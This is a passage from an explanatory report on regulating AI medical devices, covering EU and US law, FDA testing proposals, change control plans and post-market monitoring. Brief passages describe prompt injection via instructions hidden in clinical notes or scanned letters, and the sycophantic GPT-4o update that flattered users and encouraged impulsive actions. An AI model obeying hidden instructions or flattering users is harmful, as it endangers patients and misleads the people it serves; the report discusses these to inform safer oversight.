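Article 73 does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act's original timetable would bring most of these devices under the high-risk rules in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028. Even then, Article 73 will require manufacturers of AI medical devices to report only incidents that breach laws protecting fundamental rights, because EU device law already requires them to report deaths and serious injuries.

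Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers for violations. The article could bring in the company that knows most about a shared model, a company that device law often leaves out. However, the developer cannot report an incident until it learns of it. A hospital might tell the assistant's manufacturer, which might blame its own software and never contact the developer. FLARE-AI could help them reach the developer, but it does not prepare reports in the format that a particular regulator requires.

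California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers incidents such as the theft of a model's weights (its internal numbers) or a loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that recommended dangerous doses for 20 patients, even if several died. Members of the public can also report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but under the same definition.

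In the United States, reporting an ordinary clinical AI failure therefore still depends mainly on device law. If the FDA regulates the product, its manufacturer must report a death that the product may have contributed to. But a company that considers its chatbot part of the practice of medicine, as Doctronic's executives do, might not report such a death to the FDA.

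## Testing AI models and documenting their components before clinical use

### What manufacturers submit now

AI-enabled devices reach the US market by the same routes as other devices. No general rule specifies how to test a trained model, though the FDA has set testing conditions for some types of AI device through De Novo decisions.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 gives the fullest advice and covers far more than cybersecurity threats. Mondaq reproduces the FDA's table showing where each recommended document belongs in a manufacturer's submission. For example, the risk assessment goes in the risk management file, and the description of the data behind the model goes with the software documentation. The FDA also provides an example model card and an example public 510(k) summary that includes one.

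A manufacturer of pneumonia-detection software would explain where its training X-rays came from, how radiologists labelled them and how it kept the test patients out of the training data. It would also report results for different groups of patients, because overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy for one group is low. If the software is right for only 80% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients, but for about 97% of everyone else, it is still right for 95% of patients overall.

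The draft received 46 comments, according to RAPS. Two trade groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), asked for a comprehensive revision. MDMA also wanted a second draft with a new round of comments, and AdvaMed objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach" to different types of AI.

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the draft is one of the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The only new draft on the priority list concerns generative AI. These are goals rather than deadlines, and one of the seven documents the FDA hopes to finalise this year was also on last year's list.

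### How much the device does and how bad a mistake would be

For generative AI, manufacturers have even less guidance. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit within existing processes, while those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. If Lenz is right, the testing proposals could become policy before the monitoring ones.

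The FDA is considering rating each function of a device on two axes. One describes what the function does, at four levels:

- **Non-directive information**, such as a patient's risk of heart disease.
- **Action-directing information**, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care.
- **Action under a clinician's supervision.**
- **Fully autonomous action.**

The other axis rates the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In FDA examples cited by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin carries a lot, although in both cases the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection rates lower than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

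SleepBrief and NightDrip are two invented products. SleepBrief analyses recordings that patients make at home and writes a summary for their family doctor that estimates the severity of their sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing). NightDrip reads hospital patients' glucose levels and clinical notes, and adjusts their insulin infusions overnight without waiting for a nurse.

| | SleepBrief | NightDrip |
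|---|---|---|
| Activity | Non-directive information | Fully autonomous action |
| Consequence of a wrong output | Fairly limited: treatment may start late | Severe: too much insulin can kill |
| What would change its position | The doctor asks about sedatives, and it names a drug and dose | A nurse has to approve each adjustment |

SleepBrief could lose its low position. A family doctor may be unable to read the original recording and so can't tell whether the estimate is wrong. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA raises this problem for signal-processing functions in general. The FDA would also consider how a realistic conversation might develop. If SleepBrief starts recommending sedatives, it is directing action, even if it adds "talk to your doctor" to its answers. The manufacturer might therefore block questions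 about treatment.

Requiring a nurse's approval would move NightDrip down a level on the activity axis, but a wrong dose would be just as dangerous. The approval might also become a formality.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but objects that the line between informing and directing is "not self-evident". Two manufacturers might place similar products differently, and might design around the line if crossing it brought much heavier requirements. SleepBrief shows that this worry is reasonable. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples, and doesn't want the axes to unofficially replace the existing device classes. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't explained how the axes relate to Classes I to III or how much evidence each position would require.

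Neither axis measures how easily someone could attack the device. A version of NightDrip that read only glucose levels would occupy the same position as one that also read clinical notes, even though an attacker could hide instructions in the notes. If NightDrip were a cyber device, section 524B would still require its manufacturer to address that danger.

### Exams for a device

Manufacturers usually test software on a representative sample of inputs, but the FDA thinks this may be impractical for generative AI devices (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is considering a competence assessment instead, loosely modelled on how doctors take exams and then practise under supervision. The manufacturer would test the finished product, since the same foundation model can behave quite differently in different products.

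The exam stage is benchmarking, which puts the device through standard tests that involve no patients. Innolitics lists ten areas to test: three on safety, four on clinical skill, two on whether performance holds up across situations and patient groups, and one on agents. For NightDrip, a tester might enter an impossible glucose reading, disconnect a sensor or hide an instruction in a clinical note. Excessive caution would also count against NightDrip, because wards would not use a device that called a nurse every ten minutes, even if it never gave a wrong dose.

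The FDA acknowledges that a foundation model may have seen the questions in public benchmarks during training. The people who score the answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, and the FDA would apply the same condition to a language model that did the scoring. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, suggests having people annotate 1,000 reports and using those annotations to train a model to judge the next 9,000. This would save a lot of money, but the judging model might miss the same things as the device, so people would need to keep checking some of its scores.

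Clinical confirmation follows, because a device can pass every benchmark and still fail on a busy ward. The FDA describes five approaches, in roughly increasing order of rigour:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on past patients' data.
2. The device runs alongside normal care, but clinicians don't see its outputs. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
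5. The manufacturer runs a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. Old recordings with known diagnoses might be enough for SleepBrief. NightDrip is harder to test this way. In shadow deployment, nurses would still control the insulin, so each new glucose reading would reflect their decisions. The manufacturer could see where NightDrip's doses would have differed from the nurses', but not what would have happened to the patient if NightDrip had controlled the insulin. NightDrip would probably need a closely supervised trial.

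Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA also asks what standard a device should meet. It suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". A device that matches the median clinician could still repeat mistakes that a panel would catch.

The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it thinks the word implies a general, humanlike ability. It wants devices tested on the specific tasks they will perform. Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the familiar steps of verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it meets users' needs), but that the FDA has not explained how to write a specification for a device whose answers vary.

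The comparison with medical exams also has limits. Rewording a question seldom changes a doctor's answer but can change a language model's, so testers have to repeat and reword questions for a model far more than an examiner would for a doctor.

### What 3,000 clean results establish

Suppose NightDrip makes dosing decisions for 3,000 test patients, one each, and none is harmful. If the true rate of harmful decisions is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

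(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the "rule of three", which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 patients, the bound is about 0.1%, so a hospital that used NightDrip for 100,000 decisions a year could make up to about 100 harmful ones.

| Harmful decisions | Cases tested | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.16% |
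| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

The cases have to be independent. If the manufacturer reached 3,000 by rewording 300 scenarios ten times each, and NightDrip always treated all ten versions alike, the test has only 300 independent cases and the bound is 1%. Even with 3,000 independent cases, the bound rises to 0.125% if the reviewers would recognise only 80% of harmful decisions.

The bound also applies only to patients like those in the test. People with kidney failure clear insulin slowly, so a normal dose can be too much for them. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 test patients are on dialysis, and NightDrip would give 4% of such patients a harmful dose but never harms anyone else. The test has a 9% chance of finding no harmful doses (0.96⁶⁰). The overall rate among patients like those in the test is 0.08%, so the 0.1% bound is correct. But if a hospital installs NightDrip on a ward where half the patients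 are on dialysis, 2% of the system's decisions there will be harmful, 20 times the bound.

As with pumps, an attacker invalidates the inference more completely. If a sentence hidden in a clinical note always makes NightDrip multiply the dose by ten, and none of the test patients' notes contained it, the hospital learns nothing about that attack from the clean result. By the same arithmetic, if one in 10,000 malicious notes works, an attacker who can try 30,000 of them on a copy of the software has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and may then be able to use it repeatedly.

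The manufacturer can hire people to attack NightDrip before sale, but if they can't break it, the manufacturer still won't know how often it will fail. A fixed dose limit on the infusion pump would protect patients more reliably.

### Component lists for models and data

If a model in a device proves flawed despite thorough testing, a hospital needs to know which of its products use that model. A software bill of materials may not show this, because Section 524B requires manufacturers to list software components but does not mention models or datasets. A manufacturer might therefore list the software library that runs a model but not the model itself.

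An AI component list, often called an AI bill of materials, fills this gap by naming the models in a product and the data behind them. Both main SBOM formats can already hold this information. In CycloneDX, component entries can include a model card. Version 3.0 of SPDX has separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets, including a model's known limitations and a dataset's known biases.

Matching AI models across products is less reliable than matching ordinary software. A hash can confirm that two products contain identical copies of a model. But if a manufacturer retrains its copy on hospital records, the hash changes while an inherited flaw may remain, so the component list should also name the original model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the manufacturer has no file to hash and has to rely on the version name the developer provides.

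Data is even harder to document. The FDA noted in 2024 that developers of generative models typically cannot know everything in their training data. A list of components might include a huge collection of web pages, but a reader could not tell from the list that someone had planted false medical claims on a few of them.

### The proposed master file

Device makers often can't describe a foundation model in detail because its developer keeps the information secret. The FDA has therefore suggested a Foundation Model Device Master File, which the developer would submit directly to the agency. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own submission without seeing its contents.

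The FDA already accepts master files on other components. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that a similar arrangement exists for drugs, where the maker of a gel capsule can give the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. A capsule's recipe is simpler to put on file, though, because a foundation model's developer may update the model every few months.

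The file would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use. The manufacturer would still have to show that its finished device was safe and effective. The table compares the contents the FDA suggests for the file, as Hall Render reports them, with those of an SBOM and an AI component list.

| | SBOM | AI component list | Proposed master file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, versions and producers of software components | Names and versions of models and datasets | Model architecture and supported uses |
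| Origin | How components depend on each other | Original model and data sources, if known | Where the training data came from |
| Performance | Nothing | Test results and limitations, if the author adds them | Known failures, healthcare benchmarks and results by patient group |
| Future changes | End-of-support dates, which the FDA recommends | Usually nothing | Commitments on updates |
| Who sees it | The FDA, and hospitals if the manufacturer shares it | Anyone the manufacturer gives it to | The FDA |
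| What someone can match it against | Databases of software vulnerabilities | Reports of flaws in a named model or dataset | Device submissions that refer to the file |
| What it can't reveal | Whether the device uses the flawed code | Unknown errors in the data, or how the finished device behaves | Whether the finished device is safe |

Suppose researchers report that a fictional foundation model, Atlas 2, obeys instructions hidden in scanned letters. A hospital with AI component lists could search them for Atlas 2 that afternoon and disconnect the affected products. A master file would not help the hospital directly, because only the FDA could read it. But the FDA could search for submissions that referred to the file and contact the manufacturers that filed them, including any that had never given hospitals a component list.

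The master file would be more useful before a device is sold, when a reviewer wants to know how often Atlas 2 fails on medical questions. Its main weakness is that developers don't have to submit one. The FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks disclosure could become a selling point for developers whose customers need FDA clearance. That may work for a company that specialises in medical models, but device makers are probably a small part of a general-purpose developer's business.

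### Who should answer for the model?

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the discussion paper attracted more than 500 comments, over ten times as many as the 2025 draft. Besides criticising the risk axes, the Chamber of Commerce argued that the FDA should develop testing standards with industry and standards bodies rather than alone. It also asked for examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence. The Chamber drew on feedback from foundation model developers, device makers and health systems, which may not all want the same rules.

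Groups representing healthcare providers argue that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors and hospitals have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but the argument is mostly sound. A hospital can't inspect a model's training data, and few hospitals could run 3,000 test cases on every product they buy. But a hospital knows its own patients, and the maker of NightDrip may not know that a customer has installed it on a dialysis ward.

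Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, similarly told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, while hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has also called for oversight based on risk.

Some patient advocates are more worried about products that the FDA would never test. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA's proposals would not cover most of these products because they are not legally medical devices.

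Commenters had disagreed about the FDA's powers well before the discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after the agency's November 2024 advisory meeting, AdvaMed argued that existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its routes to market.

### The EU AI Act

The EU has put many of these requirements into binding law, though most do not yet apply to medical devices. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that a notified body must assess before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most diagnostic software, so SleepBrief and NightDrip would probably both be high-risk. The Act doesn't distinguish between them as the FDA's axes would, although manufacturers should do so in their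 risk management.

Under the AI Act, manufacturers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training and test data, keep logs and let people oversee the system. They will also have to protect it against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance covers similar threats but only makes recommendations. To limit duplication, manufacturers can put the evidence for the AI Act and for device law in one technical file, and the same notified body can check both.

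The European Commission proposed delaying these rules partly because the technical standards manufacturers would rely on were not ready. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a fixed date of 2 August 2028 for medical devices, a year later than originally planned. A device on the market by then is generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless its manufacturer significantly changes the design. Section 524B leaves a similar gap for older devices in the United States.

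The rules may never apply in their present form. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate revision of device law that would move medical devices into a different part of the AI Act, where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. The Commission could add AI requirements to device law instead. Manufacturers would avoid two overlapping sets of rules, but patients' protection would depend on what the Commission added.

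The delay does not affect the Act's rules for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to give companies that build on them information about the model's abilities, limitations and training data. Developers of models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. The EU requires developers to give device makers much of the information that the FDA would only invite them to put in a master file. Developers of most open-source models are exempt, though device makers can download and test those models themselves. The rules give hospitals no right to this information, but hospitals can read the summary of training data that every developer must publish.

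## Updating, monitoring and withdrawing AI models in use

### Why an update is not a patch

A manufacturer that learns of a dangerous answer from its AI model can retrain the model or rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Either change might stop that answer, but it could also affect many others. Retraining, for example, changes numbers that the model also uses to answer thousands of other questions. Software patches can have side effects too, as Abbott's patch for its bedside monitors seems to have had. But a patch usually changes a small, identifiable part of the code, and engineers can trace which functions depend on it, so they have a better idea of where to look for side effects.

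Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month. A hundred are about a blood thinner, and it gets 20 of those wrong. Retraining removes all 20 errors but raises the error rate on the other 9,900 questions from 1% to 1.3%, which adds about 30 wrong answers. A test limited to the blood thinner questions would find no errors, even though the chatbot now makes about ten more errors a month overall.

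The manufacturer therefore has to retest everything the chatbot is meant to do. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends testing the entire device after each planned change, and again with all the changes combined. It also recommends comparing the new version with the previous one and the original. Otherwise small losses could add up. If each update is allowed to lose up to ten percentage points of accuracy, three updates that each lose five points would all pass, but together they would lose 15.

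### OpenAI withdraws a ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

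The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company began restoring the previous version three days after completing the release.

Although ChatGPT was not a medical device, a clinical chatbot could fail in the same way, for example by agreeing with a patient who wants to stop taking a medicine. Patients might rate those answers highly. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. A device maker that rents a model from another company may not control the servers or have the old version.

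### A change control plan for Fibresolve

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changes to a device after sale generally require another submission. An exception is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. Covington notes that the FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly given it the power to do so.

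Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, is one of the devices with a plan. It analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes Fibresolve's first major update. Its authors included IMVARIA employees.

The first part of a plan describes the **planned changes**. Fibresolve's original model used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air they can breathe out after a deep breath. If those details are missing, the software uses the original model. The FDA wants a plan to contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also asks whether the software will install updates automatically, how often updates will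 happen and whether they will differ between hospitals.

Changes must stay within the device's intended use. In a hypothetical FDA example, the maker of a patient monitor has permission to retrain its model under a plan to reduce false alarms. The retrained model turns out to predict when a patient will become unstable, while the old one could only detect instability. The maker needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan didn't specify how to test it.

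The second part is the **test protocol**, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of the update. IMVARIA trained version 2 on different patients from those in the test. It then ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPF patients correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
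| Other patients correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's accuracy targets and to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning the test had to rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points. Version 2 passed, but the improvement was small. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and version 2 was correct for eight of them. Among patients with well-preserved lung function, both versions detected only 11.8% of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) cases.

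A ten-point margin is generous for a device that finds fewer than half of the cases. Reusing the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but if IMVARIA reuses them for several updates, its developers may gradually learn what scores well on that test. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the FDA expects it to record the result and not release the update.

The third part is the **impact assessment**. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and considers how the changes affect one another. One risk for Fibresolve is that many patients won't have had a lung function test. In the trial, 29 of the 300 patients had no result, so the original model assessed them. Only eight of the 29 had IPF, too few to show how well this fallback works.

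The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider whether to set criteria for restoring an earlier version. Without these criteria in its plan, a manufacturer could be arguing about whether an update is bad enough to reverse while hospitals are still using it. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

### Few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently, but both found that a large majority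 of devices had no plan.

Dabek and colleagues called this a possible missed opportunity but did not identify what was holding manufacturers back. One reason may be that a company has to know before its first sale what it will want to change and how it will test the result. The public summaries were also incomplete, with only 72% of the plans reporting all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users.

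### When the supplier changes the model

A change control plan works best when the manufacturer decides what to change. Many generative AI products will run on another company's foundation model, which that company may update for reasons unrelated to medicine. Suppose NightDrip, the invented insulin system, uses the fictional model Atlas 2. If Atlas 2's developer retrains it to write better code, NightDrip's maker may not know what data the developer used, which behaviours changed or even that there was an update. The maker can't describe such a change years in advance.

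NightDrip's maker could ask for a broader plan allowing any new version of Atlas that passed a full set of tests. This would be practical, but it conflicts with the FDA's preference for specific changes, and the tests might not cover whatever the new version does worse. The FDA hasn't decided how to handle the problem. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options range from having the manufacturer document a change in its own records to requiring FDA authorisation first.

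Manufacturers can protect themselves partly by contract. Innolitics recommends negotiating advance notice of changes and "version pinning", which keeps a product on one version of the model. It has also proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would probably catch a drastic change but could easily miss a modest one. In a test of 200 cases, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% means an average of six errors instead of four.

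### Three ways to monitor a model

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices suggests three kinds of monitoring after sale, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. A manufacturer could use more than one, because they detect different problems:

| Method | What happens | What it can detect | What it can miss |
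|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmarking | The manufacturer reruns the tests from before sale and checks the results against fixed thresholds | A model that has become worse at the same tasks | Problems with patients or situations that the tests don't include |
| Clinician review | Clinicians check a sample of real inputs and outputs | Wrong or unsafe answers in actual use | Rare errors, and errors that reviewers don't recognise |
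| Drift detection | Software looks for changes in patients, data, performance or parts of the model | A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a sudden change in the model's answers | Errors that leave the overall pattern unchanged |

If a hospital installs NightDrip on a dialysis ward, repeated benchmarking will show nothing unusual because the model has not changed. Drift detection should reveal that the new patients have much worse kidney function than earlier patients. Only a review of the actual doses or the patients' outcomes would show whether NightDrip was harming them.

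Clinician review is the most direct method and probably the most expensive. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. It proposes that manufacturers also document an independent clinical evaluation when such a judge selects an update. This is sensible because a judge that misses a certain kind of error could choose an update that makes that error more often, and then report no problem. The paper acknowledges that its proposals need testing and that some of its claims rest mainly on preprints.

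### How many cases does it take to notice?

Suppose 2% of the summaries that SleepBrief writes for family doctors contain a serious error, and an update raises this to 3%. The maker wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% "power"). It also wants no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference if nothing has changed. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new error rates, the number of cases to review for each version is approximately:

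*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With the numbers filled in:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

Clinicians would expect to find about 76 errors from the old version and 115 from the new one. The number of cases depends heavily on the error rates and on how the maker runs the comparison:

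| Change in error rate | Cases tested | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | Different cases for each version | 3,800 per version |
| 2% to 4% | Different cases for each version | 1,140 per version |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | Different cases for each version | 23,500 per version |
| 2% to 3% | The same cases for both versions | 1,570 in total |

The last row assumes that one version is right and the other wrong in only 2% of cases. Testing both versions on the same cases, as IMVARIA did, is therefore much more efficient. But that requires the old version, which a supplier may already have removed.

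At 50 reviews a day, clinicians will need 76 days to review 3,800 of the new version's summaries. If SleepBrief produces 500 summaries a day, doctors will have received about 380 additional summaries with serious errors by then. Reviewing more cases each day would shorten the delay, but testing the results more often would make spurious results more likely. If the maker runs a separate test at the 5% level every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one spurious result in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

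### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after sale. Innolitics, which sells testing services to manufacturers, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring covers later versions and patients. It adds that manufacturers can pay for monitoring with revenue from sales, and that a small company might otherwise run out of money before it sells anything.

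The first part of this argument is strong because no test before sale can cover every later update. Keeping a useful device off the market can also hurt patients, a concern the U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised in its comments.

The main argument against trading premarket evidence for monitoring is that patients bear the extra uncertainty, often without knowing it. If monitoring takes 76 days to reveal a problem, patients are exposed throughout that time. A manufacturer also has less reason to look for faults once it has customers to lose. There may also be little premarket evidence to give up, since Lunde found so few AI devices that had been tested on patient outcomes.

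Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Its caution seems justified unless it can make manufacturers supply that data, which may require new legal powers. As a safeguard, an authorisation could expire automatically if the manufacturer didn't submit adequate monitoring results.

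The tradeoff makes more sense for SleepBrief than for NightDrip. Doctors can correct many wrong summaries by examining the patient and ordering another test, but an insulin overdose from NightDrip can kill someone overnight, long before a monthly review.

### Recalls and hospital monitoring

IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 cleared AI devices, of which manufacturers recalled 5.8%, or about 40, mostly because of software defects. In a larger study, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that more testing before sale might have caught some of the problems.

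These figures don't show how often AI models go wrong. A recall may concern an ordinary bug in the software around the model, and newer devices have had less time for anyone to find faults. A model that slowly becomes less accurate might never appear in the figures if nobody notices.

Hospitals could notice some of these problems, but many don't check for them. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. The survey covered predictive models in general, many of which are not FDA-authorised devices. A hospital that had evaluated a model might not have done so again after an update.

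The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and others. A manufacturer can combine data from many hospitals, which makes it easier to reach 3,800 cases, while a hospital knows when it has bought a new scanner or opened a new ward. It would therefore make sense for the manufacturer to do most of the statistical work and for hospitals to report such changes and supply outcome data.

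### Who can switch a model off?

A hospital can usually act fastest. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients so much that the model was raising false alarms, as Finlayson and colleagues later described in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The hospital had a committee responsible for clinical AI, so someone had a reason to monitor the model and the authority to turn it off.

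A manufacturer can withdraw its device from every hospital, and the FDA can order it to. But the FDA regulates the finished device, not the foundation model by itself. An order against NightDrip's maker would not stop another company from using the same model in a product outside device law. The model's developer could cut off every product that uses it at once, but might not know which hospitals were depending on the model at the time.

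Switching a model off is safe only if clinicians can take over its work. Suppose NightDrip adjusts insulin every hour for 20 patients, and a nurse needs ten minutes per patient to do the same. Replacing it would take 200 minutes of nursing time every hour, or four extra nurses. A hospital that had reduced its night staff after installing NightDrip could not find them at short notice. The hospital would need a simpler insulin protocol that its nurses had already practised.

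Clinicians may also become less skilled at tasks they have handed to AI. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI detection. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain some of the drop, but it is a good reason not to assume that doctors can simply return to their earlier performance if the AI is withdrawn.

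### When a supplier retires a version

Unlike an unsupported infusion pump, a model that runs on a supplier's servers stops working when the supplier retires it. This removes outdated models from use, but a hospital can't keep using one while it looks for a replacement.

In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That may be enough for a company that uses the model to draft emails, but NightDrip's maker would have to test the whole device with a new model and, unless its change control plan covered the switch, make another submission to the FDA. Even the review in the SleepBrief example, which would take 76 days at 50 cases a day, would last longer than the 60-day minimum.

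A device maker can reduce this risk by negotiating a longer period of support before it sells the product. It can also keep its own copy of an open-weight model and run it for as long as it likes. Nobody could then change or retire the model without the maker's knowledge, but the maker would have to fix newly discovered flaws itself. If it stopped, the product could become a legacy device, like an unsupported pump.

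## Cars, industrial plants and AI outside device law

The FDA can keep a pump off the market until the manufacturer supplies evidence that the pump is secure. Regulators lack this power over many other products that run on software, so the medical rules may be hard to copy. The medical system has three other advantages, at least in part: one manufacturer is responsible for the finished device, somebody knows who uses it, and there is a way to deliver a fix. Cars, industrial plants and health AI outside device law each have only some of these advantages.

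### The 2015 attack on a Jeep

From 2010, researchers showed that they could affect a car's physical systems by sending messages over its internal network. Critics replied that an attacker would need close physical access, according to *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015). In July 2015, Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller answered that objection by taking over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away during a test drive for *Wired* magazine.

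They got in wirelessly through the touch-screen entertainment system and used it to reach the rest of the car. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. The car did not block strangers from reaching it over the mobile phone network, and its entertainment system was not properly separated from the systems that controlled driving.

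The researchers had told Fiat Chrysler in advance, so a patch was ready. eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* reports that the company at first only told owners they could download the patch from a website or go to a dealer. Within days of Wired's article, it recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. Fiat Chrysler said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution", but Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, cited a report that the government had pressed it to act.

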